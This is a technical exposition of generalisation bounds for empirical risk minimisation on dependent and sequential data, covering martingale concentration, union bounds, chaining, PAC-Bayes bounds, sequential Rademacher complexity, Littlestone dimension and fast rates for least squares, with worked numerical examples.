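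Valid versions of McDiarmid's inequality for dependent data have a weaker exponent. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) uses a graph whose edges connect observations that depend on each other, and divides the exponent by the graph's fractional colouring number. This is roughly the number of groups we need if no group may contain two connected observations. When the data consist of 1,000 independent flips, each copied ten times, the number is 10, and the 10,000 observations count as 1,000. When all 10,000 are copies of one flip, every pair is connected, so the number is 10,000 and the bound for $x=0.4$ is again 0.73. The graph records only whether two observations are dependent, not how strongly. If each observation depends even slightly on all the earlier ones, every pair is again connected, and more data do not improve the bound.

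## How does a bound for one fixed hypothesis extend to the one that was chosen?

The hypothesis $\hat f$ that ERM returns depends on the whole sample, so its differences $D_t(\hat f)$ need not have mean zero given the past. A common mistake is to apply the Azuma–Hoeffding or Freedman inequality to its losses anyway, and the resulting bound can fail badly.

Suppose 10,000 distinct inputs arrive in a known order, each label is a fair coin flip, and the class contains all $2^{10{,}000}$ ways of labelling the inputs. Every hypothesis then has a conditional risk of 0.5. But one hypothesis matches every label, and ERM returns it with an average loss of zero. Subtracting 0.5 from each of its losses and adding the results gives −5,000. For a hypothesis fixed before the labels were drawn, Azuma–Hoeffding with $\delta=0.01$ keeps this sum above −152 with probability at least 0.99.

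We could give the differences mean zero by subtracting $\mathbb E[\ell_t(\hat f)\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]$, with the random $\hat f$ inside the expectation. ERM always fits the labels here, so this expectation and every difference are zero. The resulting martingale is useless because we have subtracted the expected training loss instead of the conditional risk.

If we refit after every observation, the hypothesis that ERM returns on the first $t-1$ observations is predictable, so its loss on observation $t$, minus the conditional mean, is a martingale difference. In the coin-flip example these losses average about 0.5, as they should. For independent data, Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, describe how to average the successive predictors into one that has a risk guarantee. That guarantee does not apply to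 $\hat f$, for which we need a bound that holds for every hypothesis ERM might have returned.

### Union bounds, with and without a prior

For a class of $N$ hypotheses, the union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$ in whichever inequality we use. If every hypothesis has a predictable variance of at most 100 and increments of size at most 1, going from one hypothesis to 1,000 raises Freedman's bound on the sum from 33 to 56. This only works if the bound's dependence on $\delta$ is explicit. Van der Laan points out that we cannot combine separate statements of convergence in probability, with unspecified constants, into a statement about a growing collection.

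In the coin-flip example, the union bound over all $2^{10{,}000}$ labellings allows a gap of up to 0.589. The actual gap is 0.5, so the bound holds. It is too loose to guarantee that the chosen hypothesis predicts better than chance, which is correct because no hypothesis can do so on coin flips.

The hypotheses need not share the failure probability equally. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis a weight $\pi(f)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta\pi(f)$. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

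$$\bar L(f)<\hat L(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The class can be infinite, as long as we can list its members. If the $k$-th hypothesis on the list has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, then with 10,000 observations the allowance is 0.016 for the first and 0.030 for the thousandth. Equal weights on the first thousand would give each an allowance of 0.024. Code lengths provide such weights for language models. We have to choose the list before seeing the data, because moving the weight to $\hat f$ afterwards would repeat the original mistake. ERM also doesn't use the weights, so it may return a hypothesis with a large allowance when another had nearly the same average loss and a much smaller allowance.

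### Covering the class at one scale

A class with continuous parameters has too many members to list, but many of them make nearly the same predictions. A *cover* at scale $\alpha$ is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within $\alpha$ of some function in the set. If "within $\alpha$" means that the two functions differ by at most $\alpha$ on every possible input, we can choose the cover before seeing the data, and the martingale inequalities apply to each of its members.

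For example, let a hypothesis be a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1. An input is a list of ten non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the prediction is the weighted average. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and absolute error as the loss, changing each of the ten numbers by at most $\alpha$ changes every loss by at most $\alpha$. Dividing each number's range into cells of width $2\alpha$ gives a cover with $(1/2\alpha)^{10}$ members. Moving from $\hat f$ to its nearest member changes the average loss by at most $\alpha$, and the conditional risk by at most $\alpha$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ the conditional risk of every hypothesis exceeds its average loss by less than

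$$2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{10\ln(1/2\alpha)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.137 at $\alpha=0.05$, 0.059 at $\alpha=0.002$ and 0.067 at $\alpha=0.0001$. The finest cover, at $\alpha=0.0001$, has about $10^{37}$ members, but its bound is only 0.008 larger than the one at $\alpha=0.002$.

### Chaining over many scales

For richer classes, the logarithm of the covering number grows quickly as $\alpha$ shrinks, and using a single scale gives a loose bound. A fine cover has many members, and the union bound does not use the similarity between neighbouring members' losses. *Chaining* approximates each function by a sequence of functions from increasingly fine covers, at scales $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14$ and so on. The approximations at scales $2^{-j}$ and $2^{-(j-1)}$ differ by at most $3\cdot2^{-j}$, so Azuma–Hoeffding gives a bound on their difference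 that shrinks in proportion. Finer scales have more of these differences, but each is smaller. Adding up the bounds gives an integral over scales.

Write $N(s)$ for the size of the cover at scale $s$. For losses between −1 and 1, results in Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, imply that both of the following bound the expected value of the largest gap in the class:

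$$2\alpha+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\alpha)}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8\alpha+\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(s)}\,ds .$$

The first bound uses one scale and the second uses chaining. Suppose $\ln N(s)=1/s$, which is roughly how covers grow for functions on an interval with slope at most 1. The best one-scale bound then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ and the chained bound like $n^{-1/2}$. But the chained bound has larger constants, so it is the smaller of the two only above about a million observations. At 10,000 observations, it is 0.47 and the one-scale bound is 0.22.

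The chain can start below the coarsest scale. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Balázs, Szepesvári and György, 2018) uses a single cover at some scale $\varepsilon$ and chains only below it, where $\varepsilon$ can be chosen to balance the contributions of the cover and the chain. Its theorem assumes independent data.

Chaining with Freedman's inequality also requires controlling the predictable variance of every difference along the chain, and this variance is random. Sara van de Geer handled this for martingales by enclosing each function between a lower and an upper bound, under a given distribution of the data. *Sequential causal inference in a single world of connected units* (Bibaut, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) applies an adaptive form of chaining to a variance-sensitive inequality for sequences whose dependence fades with time, and uses the result to derive an exponential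 bound for ERM. Chaining also applies to policies learned from adaptive experiments.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for mixtures of martingales

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a randomised predictor, which draws a hypothesis from a distribution $\rho$ each time it predicts. The distribution $\rho$ may depend on the data in any way, but a second distribution $\pi$, the prior, has to be fixed in advance.

The proof extends the supermartingale argument by one step. Let $S_n(f)$ be the sum of the martingale differences of $f$, each of size at most 1, and let $V_n(f)$ be its predictable variance. For a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the process $\exp(\lambda S_n(f)-(e-2)\lambda^2V_n(f))$ is a supermartingale for every $f$. Its average over $f$ drawn from $\pi$ is therefore a supermartingale too, and by Ville's inequality this average stays below $1/\delta$ for all $n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To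 get from $\pi$ to $\rho$, we use the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for every function $h$ and every $\rho$:

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[h(f)]\le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\mathbb E_{f\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(f)}\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ is the average under $\rho$ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. It is zero when $\rho=\pi$ and grows as $\rho$ concentrates where $\pi$ put little weight. Taking $h$ to be the exponent of the supermartingale gives, for all $\rho$ and all $n$ simultaneously,

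$$\mathbb E_{\rho}[S_n(f)]<\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+(e-2)\lambda\,\mathbb E_\rho[V_n(f)].$$

The same bound holds for $-S_n$, which is the direction that matters when the data understate a hypothesis's loss.

If $\rho$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis in a countable class, the divergence is $\ln(1/\pi(f))$, as in the prior-weighted union bound. In a continuous class with a continuous prior, the divergence is infinite for any single hypothesis, so the bound is vacuous for the one that ERM returns. It can still bound the average loss over a region around that hypothesis. In the ten-parameter example, suppose the prior is uniform and $\rho$ is uniform on a cube of side 0.01 containing $\hat f$. The divergence is $10\ln100\approx46$, the logarithm of the size of a cover with cells of the same width. If a cube of side 0.1 has nearly as low an average loss,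 we can use it instead and reduce the divergence to about 23. With a cover, we would have had to choose the width before seeing the data.

The bound still requires a fixed $\lambda$. Balsubramani (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, averages over a distribution of $\lambda$ instead. The resulting bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_\rho[V_n]\,\big(\ln\ln\mathbb E_\rho[V_n]+\ln(1/\delta)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\big)}$$

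and holds for every $\rho$ at all times after the variance has passed a certain level. An earlier bound by Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues covers one fixed time and has $\ln\ln n$ where Balsubramani has $\ln\ln\mathbb E_\rho[V_n]$. For a single hypothesis with increments of size at most 1 and a predictable variance of 100, Balsubramani's theorem gives 58 at $\delta=0.01$. Freedman's inequality gives 33, but for one direction only and with the cap on the variance known in advance.

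The printed proof makes the selection mistake when it bounds an expectation for each fixed $\rho$ and then applies that bound to a $\rho$ that depends on the data. This is easy to fix by moving the divergence to the other side of the inequality before taking the expectation, as the derivation above effectively does.

### A simple class that fits every coin flip

Most classification theory for independent data uses the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all possible ways. Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which predict 1 above some point $\theta$ and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1 because a threshold can give a single input either label but can't give 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. For independent data, finite VC dimension guarantees that the largest gap in the class shrinks to zero, even without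 a cover that works on every input.

With sequential data, a bound for one fixed hypothesis does not extend to the one that was chosen, as threshold classifiers show. The first input is 1/2, and a fair coin decides its label. Thresholds below 1/2 fit a label of 1, and thresholds above 1/2 fit a label of 0. Each later input is the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that fit every label so far, and its label is decided by another coin flip.

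| Step | Input | Label | Thresholds that fit every label so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | between 0 and 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | between 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0 | between 3/8 and 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 1 | between 3/8 and 7/16 |

After 10,000 steps, an interval of length $2^{-10{,}000}$ remains, and every threshold inside it has an average loss of zero. But each label was a fair coin flip given the past, so every threshold has a conditional risk of 0.5. The gap between the two is 0.5 with probability 1 for a sequence of any length. Rakhlin and Sridharan give a version without labels in which the expected gap is exactly 1/2.

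All thresholds are equally bad here, so ERM's choice adds no excess risk. That changes if each input comes with a hint that matches the label with probability 0.6, and the class gains one rule that follows the hint. The VC dimension is now at most 2. The new rule has a conditional risk of 0.4 and an average loss close to that, but ERM picks a threshold with an average loss of 0 and a conditional risk of 0.5. Its excess conditional risk is 0.1, and more data won't reduce it.

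The construction needs inputs of unlimited precision, because bisection runs out of midpoints after 53 steps if inputs have 53 binary digits. With such inputs there are only about $2^{53}$ distinguishable thresholds, so a plain union bound keeps the gap below 0.046 at 10,000 observations.

### From lists of inputs to trees

On any list of $n$ distinct inputs, thresholds produce only $n+1$ patterns of labels. The classical proof uses this count in *symmetrisation*, the comparison with a second sample that failed for the copied coin. It randomly swaps corresponding observations between the two samples and applies a union bound over the patterns on the combined list. Under bisection, swapping one observation would have changed every later input, so there is no fixed list on which to count patterns.

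Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari therefore replace the list with a binary tree. Let $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2. A tree $\mathbf z$ specifies a first input $z_1$, a second input $z_2(\varepsilon_1)$ that may depend on the first sign, a third $z_3(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$, and so on. The *sequential Rademacher complexity* of a class is

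$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\sup_{\mathbf z}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\varepsilon_t f\big(z_t(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

Sequential Rademacher complexity measures how well, in expectation, the best function in the class can match random signs when each input may depend on the earlier signs, so that the possible inputs form a tree. If the inputs don't depend on the signs, the tree reduces to a list and the expectation is the ordinary Rademacher complexity. For thresholds, the ordinary complexity is about 0.008 with $n = 10{,}000$ inputs, but the sequential complexity is 0.5 for every $n$, because on the bisection tree some threshold equals 1 exactly where the sign is $+1$.

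When $\mathcal F$ is the class of losses, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the expected value of the largest difference $\bar L(f)-\hat L(f)$ is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ for every distribution of the sequence. For some distribution, this expected value is also at least $\tfrac12\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from that term, the complexity therefore matches the worst-case expected value up to a constant factor.

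### The uniform martingale law

A class satisfies the *uniform martingale law of large numbers* if, for every $\delta>0$,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\;\sup_{\mathbb P}\;\mathbb P\Big(\sup_{n\ge m}\,\sup_{f}\,\big|\hat L_n(f)-\bar L_n(f)\big|>\delta\Big)=0,$$

where the subscript marks the number of observations and the outer supremum runs over all distributions of the sequence, with any dependence at all. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that a class of bounded functions satisfies this law exactly when its sequential Rademacher complexity tends to zero, and exactly when a certain dimension is finite.

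For functions with two values, this is the *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988 to count the mistakes of online learners. It is the depth of the largest complete binary tree of inputs such that, for every path of labels down the tree, some function in the class produces those labels. It is at least as large as the VC dimension, which is defined the same way but with a list of inputs instead of a tree. For thresholds it is infinite, since the bisection tree can have any depth, but with 53-digit inputs it is 53. For real-valued functions, each node also has a reference value, and the label there determines whether the function must be at least $\alpha/2$ above or below it. The resulting *sequential fat-shattering dimension* must be finite for every $\alpha>0$.

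The proof needs covers that let the choice of covering element depend on the path through the tree. For example, take the $2^{n-1}$ functions on a tree of depth $n$ that are 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. A union bound over all of them would be too loose, but along any one path each function is either 0 throughout or 1 only at the last step. Two trees of values therefore suffice if we may choose between them after seeing the path. With covers of this kind, a class of Littlestone dimension $d$ needs at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom ni$ trees, which matches the classical bound on the number of patterns for VC dimension $d$.

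Take the functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. This class is infinite, and its Littlestone dimension is 1. With 10,000 observations and 0–1 loss, the tree count bounds the expected largest gap by 0.086. The high-probability inequality that Rakhlin and colleagues use to prove the law is much looser:

$$\mathbb P\Big(\sup_f|\hat L(f)-\bar L(f)|>\alpha\Big)\le 8\Big(\frac{16en}{\alpha}\Big)^{d(\alpha/8)}e^{-n\alpha^2/128},$$

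where $d(\alpha/8)$ is the sequential fat-shattering dimension at scale $\alpha/8$. For the same class and $\delta=0.01$, it gives a gap of 0.51 at 10,000 observations and 0.059 at a million.

These covers grow with $n$, which adds a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to the error. Rakhlin and colleagues left open whether covers in average squared distance could avoid this. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) notes that a tight bound on the sequential Rademacher complexity of Littlestone classes had also remained open. *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (Shao and Tao, 2026) settled the covering question by showing that, for some constant $C$ and any number of observations, a class of Littlestone dimension $d$ has a cover of at most $(C/\varepsilon)^{2d}$ members at scale $\varepsilon$. The cover is a single family of prediction rules that works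 for every input sequence, and so for every tree. Using this bound in the chaining integral gives an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, with no logarithm of $n$.

The law concerns risk over the steps already taken, which limits its use to a learner who must predict the next outcome. Suppose the inputs are all distinct, every label is 0, and the class again contains the functions that equal 1 at a single point. After $t$ observations, ERM may return the function that equals 1 at input $t+1$, since that function has made no errors so far. With a bad rule for breaking ties, this can happen at every step. Each returned hypothesis has zero conditional risk over its own past, so the law holds, yet ERM gets every prediction wrong. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that some classes are learnable online but not by ERM. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online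 Learning* (2025) states that, for fully adversarial data, a class is learnable by some method if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

### What brings the ordinary measures back

Bisection works because each input depends on the earlier labels. Suppose instead that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, while the labels may still depend on everything that came before. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) prove in *Online Learning* that the ordinary Rademacher complexity is then enough. The random signs no longer affect the inputs, so the tree of inputs becomes a list. The labels enter only through the loss, and a comparison inequality removes them if the loss changes no faster than the prediction. For thresholds with 10,000 independent inputs, the expected largest gap is at most about 0.016. If the labels are coin flips and the inputs are uniform, the best threshold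 has an average loss of about 0.492, compared with zero under bisection.

The inputs don't have to be fully independent. It can be enough that they are *$\sigma$-smooth*, which means that, given the past, the density of the next input is never more than $1/\sigma$ times that of some fixed distribution. This prevents an adversary from choosing inputs exactly. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (Block, Rakhlin and Shetty, 2024) uses a coupling that draws $k$ independent points at each step so that the actual input is almost always one of them. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 10,000 steps, drawing 146 points per step is enough to include the actual input at every step with probability above 99.5%. All the inputs then lie among 1.46 million independent points, and on a set of that size thresholds have Littlestone dimension 20 instead of infinity. *Smoothed Online Learning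 is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) uses this idea to bound the sequential complexity by ordinary VC-type dimensions, up to logarithmic factors.

Smooth data do not give ERM every guarantee that independent data would. Block and colleagues refit ERM before every step and add up its squared prediction errors on each step's input. They assume that the class contains the true conditional mean. With independent data, one would expect this total to grow like $\ln T$ over $T$ steps. With smooth data, they prove a bound of order $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ for a class of fixed VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors, and show that ERM cannot in general do better than $\sqrt{T}$.

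Ordinary measures also suffice for many sequences whose dependence fades with time. The 2013 paper by Rakhlin and colleagues lists several such results, which compare the average loss with a single expected value rather than with the conditional risk.

For some classes, the sequential and ordinary measures agree without any assumption on the data. One example is the class of linear functions $f(z)=\langle w,z\rangle$ with $w$ and $z$ of length at most 1. The largest signed average over this class is the length of the vector $\frac1n\sum_t\varepsilon_tz_t$. The terms $\varepsilon_tz_t$ are uncorrelated even when $z_t$ depends on the earlier signs, so the expected length is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions, or 0.01 for 10,000 observations. Rakhlin and Sridharan also suggest replacing a threshold's jump with a ramp, which removes the need for infinite precision.

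Going from predictions to losses can still introduce a large factor into the bound. When inputs are independent, the comparison inequality needs no extra factor if the loss changes no faster than the prediction. For arbitrary sequences, the version Rakhlin and colleagues proved in 2013 multiplies the complexity by $8\big(1+4\sqrt2\,\ln^{3/2}(en^2)\big)$, which is about 3,900 at 10,000 observations.

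## How does the low variance of the excess loss give a faster error rate?

In the running example of 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the bound of 0.049 on ERM's excess risk uses only the range of the losses. But a hypothesis close to the truth makes nearly the same predictions as the truth, so its excess loss is small at every step and its sum over the observations fluctuates little. For squared error, this lets us prove a bound that shrinks like $1/n$, called a *fast rate*, instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

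Let $x_t$ be the input and $y_t$ the outcome at step $t$. Suppose that outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and that the problem is realisable, meaning that the class contains a function $f^*$ with $\mathbb E[y_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1},x_t]=f^*(x_t)$.

### A mean and a variance that shrink together

Write $g_t=f(x_t)-f^*(x_t)$ for the difference between the two predictions and $w_t=y_t-f^*(x_t)$ for the noise. The excess loss of $f$ is then

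$$z_t(f)=(f(x_t)-y_t)^2-(f^*(x_t)-y_t)^2=g_t^2-2g_tw_t .$$

Realisability means that $w_t$ has mean zero given the past and the current input, so the last term averages to zero and

$$\mathbb E[z_t(f)\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]=\mathbb E[g_t^2\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}].$$

The excess conditional risk of $f$ is therefore its mean squared distance from the truth. Without realisability, $g_tw_t$ can have a non-zero mean, and a function far from $f^*$ can have an average excess loss of zero.

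For the variance, write $z_t=g_t(g_t-2w_t)$. The second factor equals $f(x_t)+f^*(x_t)-2y_t$, which lies between −2 and 2, so $z_t^2\le4g_t^2$. This needs no assumption about the noise. Combining it with the formula for the mean, which does need realisability, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1})\le4\,\mathbb E[z_t\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}].$$

*Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* (Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues, 2012) proves both facts for a learner that chooses actions and sees only the rewards of the actions it chooses. The learner can use any rule for choosing that does not depend on the upcoming reward.

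Suppose a hypothesis has a mean squared distance of 0.013 at every step. Over 10,000 observations, its total excess loss has an expected value of 130 and a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{4\cdot130}\approx23$. ERM can choose it over $f^*$ only if the total falls more than five standard deviations below its expected value. If we knew only that the excess loss at each step lies between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of the total could be as large as 100, and a total of zero or less would not be surprising.

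### Absorbing the variance

Let $Z(f)=\sum_tz_t(f)$ be the total excess loss and $D(f)=\sum_t\mathbb E[g_t^2\mid\mathcal G_{t-1}]$ its predictable part. The difference $D(f)-Z(f)$ is a sum of martingale differences, each at most 2. Apply Freedman's inequality in the fixed-$\lambda$ form that *Taming the Monster* (2014) uses for bandits. For any $\lambda\le1/2$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

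$$D(f)-Z(f)\le(e-2)\lambda V(f)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

where $V(f)$ is the predictable variance. We have just shown that $V(f)\le4D(f)$. With $\lambda=1/(8(e-2))\approx0.17$, the variance term is at most half of $D(f)$, so we can move it to the left side. A union bound over $N$ hypotheses then gives, for all of them at once,

$$\tfrac12D(f)\le Z(f)+8(e-2)\ln(N/\delta).$$

ERM's total excess loss $Z(\hat f)$ is at most zero, because $f^*$ is in the class that ERM searches. This is the second place where the proof needs realisability. Hence

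$$D(\hat f)\le16(e-2)\ln(N/\delta)\approx11.5\ln(N/\delta).$$

The right side does not contain $n$. In the running example it is 132, so the mean squared error relative to the truth is at most 0.013, compared with 0.049 from Azuma–Hoeffding. With 100,000 observations the right side is still 132, so the bound on the mean is 0.0013, compared with 0.016 from Azuma–Hoeffding.

Here the proof compares the variance with the mean at each step, so the same $\lambda$ works for every value of $V(f)$. Freedman's inequality therefore needs no preset limit, guess or grid of values for the variance. By Ville's inequality, the bound also holds for all $n$ simultaneously, so it remains valid for someone who refits after every observation.

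The fast rate helps most when a model is refitted repeatedly. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study a bandit algorithm that refits a reward model by least squares before each round, then draws an action at random, favouring actions with high predicted rewards but staying close to a reference policy. The total squared error of each fit stays nearly constant, so the error per round falls like $1/t$. Over $T$ rounds, these errors add up to about $\ln T$, whereas errors of order $1/\sqrt t$ would add up to about $2\sqrt T$.

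Their bound on the total is $72\ln(2NT^3/\delta)$. For 1,000 reward models and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,870, or 0.29 per round, which is hardly informative. The single-$\lambda$ argument lowers it to 132 and covers the same adaptive policies and all rounds at once. For a fixed strength of regularisation, it would also improve the order of their regret bound from $\ln T\,\ln(NT/\delta)$ to $\ln T\,\ln(N/\delta)$.

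### The basic inequality of least squares

A second proof works with the noise directly. ERM's total squared error is no larger than that of $f^*$, so $\sum_t(g_t^2-2g_tw_t)\le0$ for $f=\hat f$. Rearranging gives the *basic inequality* of least squares:

$$\sum_{t=1}^ng_t^2\le2\sum_{t=1}^nw_tg_t .$$

It requires $f^*$ to be in the class but nothing about probability. The chosen function can be far from the truth only if its difference from the truth correlates with the noise. Doubling both sides and subtracting $\sum_tg_t^2$ gives

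$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^ng_t^2\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(4w_tg_t-g_t^2\big)\;\le\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(4w_tg_t-g_t^2\big).$$

Ziemann and Tu (2022) define this supremum as the *martingale offset complexity* in *Learning with little mixing*. *Learning with Square Loss* (2015) develops an earlier version for independent data, with random signs in place of the noise. Keeping the noise avoids symmetrisation, which is needed to introduce random signs and can fail for dependent data.

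To bound the complexity for a finite class, we assume the noise is *$\sigma^2$-sub-Gaussian* given the past and the current input, that is, $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda w_t}\mid\mathcal G_{t-1},x_t]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. Normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies this. So does the noise in any outcome between 0 and 1, with $\sigma=1/2$, by the exponential-moment bound used to prove Azuma–Hoeffding. The condition implies that the noise has mean zero, so this step also needs realisability.

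Fix $f$ and count $x_t$ as part of the past at step $t$. Then $g_t$ is predictable, and

$$\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{s\le t}w_sg_s-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}2\sum_{s\le t}g_s^2\Big)$$

is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$4\sum_tw_tg_t\le\frac{4\ln(1/\delta)}\lambda+2\lambda\sigma^2\sum_tg_t^2 .$$

At $\lambda=1/(2\sigma^2)$ the last term equals $\sum_tg_t^2$, which the offset cancels. After a union bound, the martingale offset complexity is at most $8\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta)/n$, and the same bound holds for ERM's mean squared distance from the truth on the observed inputs. In the running example, where $\sigma=1/2$, the total squared distance is at most 23 and the mean is at most 0.0023.

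The cancellation explains the fast rate. For a function at total squared distance $r^2$, the term $4\sum_tw_tg_t$ rarely exceeds about $4\sigma r\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$, which is linear in $r$, while the offset grows like $r^2$. Their difference is largest at $r=2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$, where it equals $8\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta)$. A function much farther away is unlikely to correlate with the noise strongly enough for the difference to be positive. *Learning nonlinear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2020) attributes the fast rate to the offset, which enters as a negative quadratic term.

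Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, obtain the same constant for data that a reinforcement-learning agent collects. In their proof, they say that $\sum_tw_tg_t$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma(\sum_tg_t^2)^{1/2}$, treating the scale as fixed. But the scale is random because later inputs can depend on earlier noise, and the stopped coin game shows that such a statement can fail. Their theorem still holds because they then use a $\lambda$ that depends only on $\sigma$, and for a fixed $\lambda$ the supermartingale gives the inequality they need.

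### Why the constants differ

The constant 11.5 is nearly six times the constant 2 (which is $8\sigma^2$ for $\sigma=1/2$). Half of the 11.5 comes from a crude variance bound, which uses 4 as the upper bound on the average of $(g_t-2w_t)^2$ given the input. This average equals $g_t^2$ plus four times the noise variance. A variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the average is at most 2, which lowers the constant to 5.7.

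Treating the input as known gives the next reduction, because the only random part of $z_t$ is then $-2g_tw_t$, whose variance is at most $g_t^2$. Freedman's inequality with $\lambda=1/2$ then gives 3.1. Using the sub-Gaussian property of the noise instead reduces this to 2.

| Argument | Squared distance it bounds | Multiple of $\ln(N/\delta)$ | Mean at $n=10{,}000$ | Mean at $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
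| Azuma–Hoeffding | expected given the past | – | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| Freedman, variance at most 4 × mean | expected given the past | 11.5 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| Freedman, variance at most 2 × mean | expected given the past | 5.7 | 0.0066 | 0.00066 |
| Freedman, inputs known | on the observed inputs | 3.1 | 0.0036 | 0.00036 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise, inputs known | on the observed inputs | 2 | 0.0023 | 0.00023 |

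The results in the last two rows directly cover only the inputs that occurred. Deriving a bound on expected distance from them requires a further argument, which can fail if two different functions are nearly indistinguishable on the data. However, the sub-Gaussian argument does not require bounded predictions or outcomes.

Freedman's inequality can still give the smaller bound when the noise variance is low. Suppose the outcomes are clicks on advertisements, and every true or predicted click probability is at most 0.05. The noise variance is then at most 0.0475, and Freedman's inequality with known inputs bounds the total by $0.55\ln(N/\delta)$, which is 6.3 in the running example. The sub-Gaussian argument with $\sigma=1/2$ still gives 23, or a mean of 0.0023. This is barely below the trivial bound of 0.0025, which holds because the predictions differ by at most 0.05.

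### Classes with infinitely many functions

Agarwal and colleagues left infinite classes open. They expected a direct covering argument to bring back the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, and they knew of no sufficiently strong inequality for the supremum of a family of martingales. For small enough classes, a very fine cover solves the problem. If a cover has $N(\alpha)$ members within $\alpha$ on every input, moving from $\hat f$ to its nearest member changes $\sum_tw_tg_t$ by at most $\alpha n$ and $\sum_tg_t^2$ by at most $2\alpha n$. Following these changes through the second proof gives

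$$\sum_{t=1}^ng_t^2\le8\sigma^2\ln\frac{N(\alpha)}\delta+6\alpha n .$$

In the earlier example with ten parameters, $N(\alpha)=(1/2\alpha)^{10}$. With 10,000 observations and $\alpha=0.0003$, the mean squared distance is at most 0.018. If $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/n$, the last term stays constant and the first grows by only a multiple of $\ln n$, so the rate is $1/n$ up to a logarithmic factor. Ayoub and colleagues extend their bound to infinite classes in the same way.

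*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) and *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) replace $\ln N$ by the *pseudo-dimension*, which extends VC dimension to real-valued functions, multiplied by a logarithm of the number of rounds. In active learning the inputs are usually independent draws, and the learner chooses only which labels to ask for. A small pseudo-dimension would not be enough if the inputs could depend on earlier labels. For example, suppose the class consists of the earlier threshold classifiers and the constant function 1/2, the inputs are chosen by bisection, and each label is a fair coin flip. The constant function is the true conditional mean, so the problem is realisable. But ERM returns a threshold that fits every label, and its squared distance from the truth is 0.25 at every input, however many there are.

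A single cover does not give the faster rate for richer classes. If $\ln N(s)=1/s$, for example, the best choice of $\alpha$ bounds the mean squared distance by about $6.9/\sqrt n$, apart from a small term for $\delta$. *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni, 2022) recovers part of the faster rate by chaining the offset process, which gives a rate of $n^{-2/3}$ for the expected squared distance in this example. At 10,000 observations the chaining bound is 0.082, against 0.069 from a single cover, but it becomes the smaller one at about 28,000.

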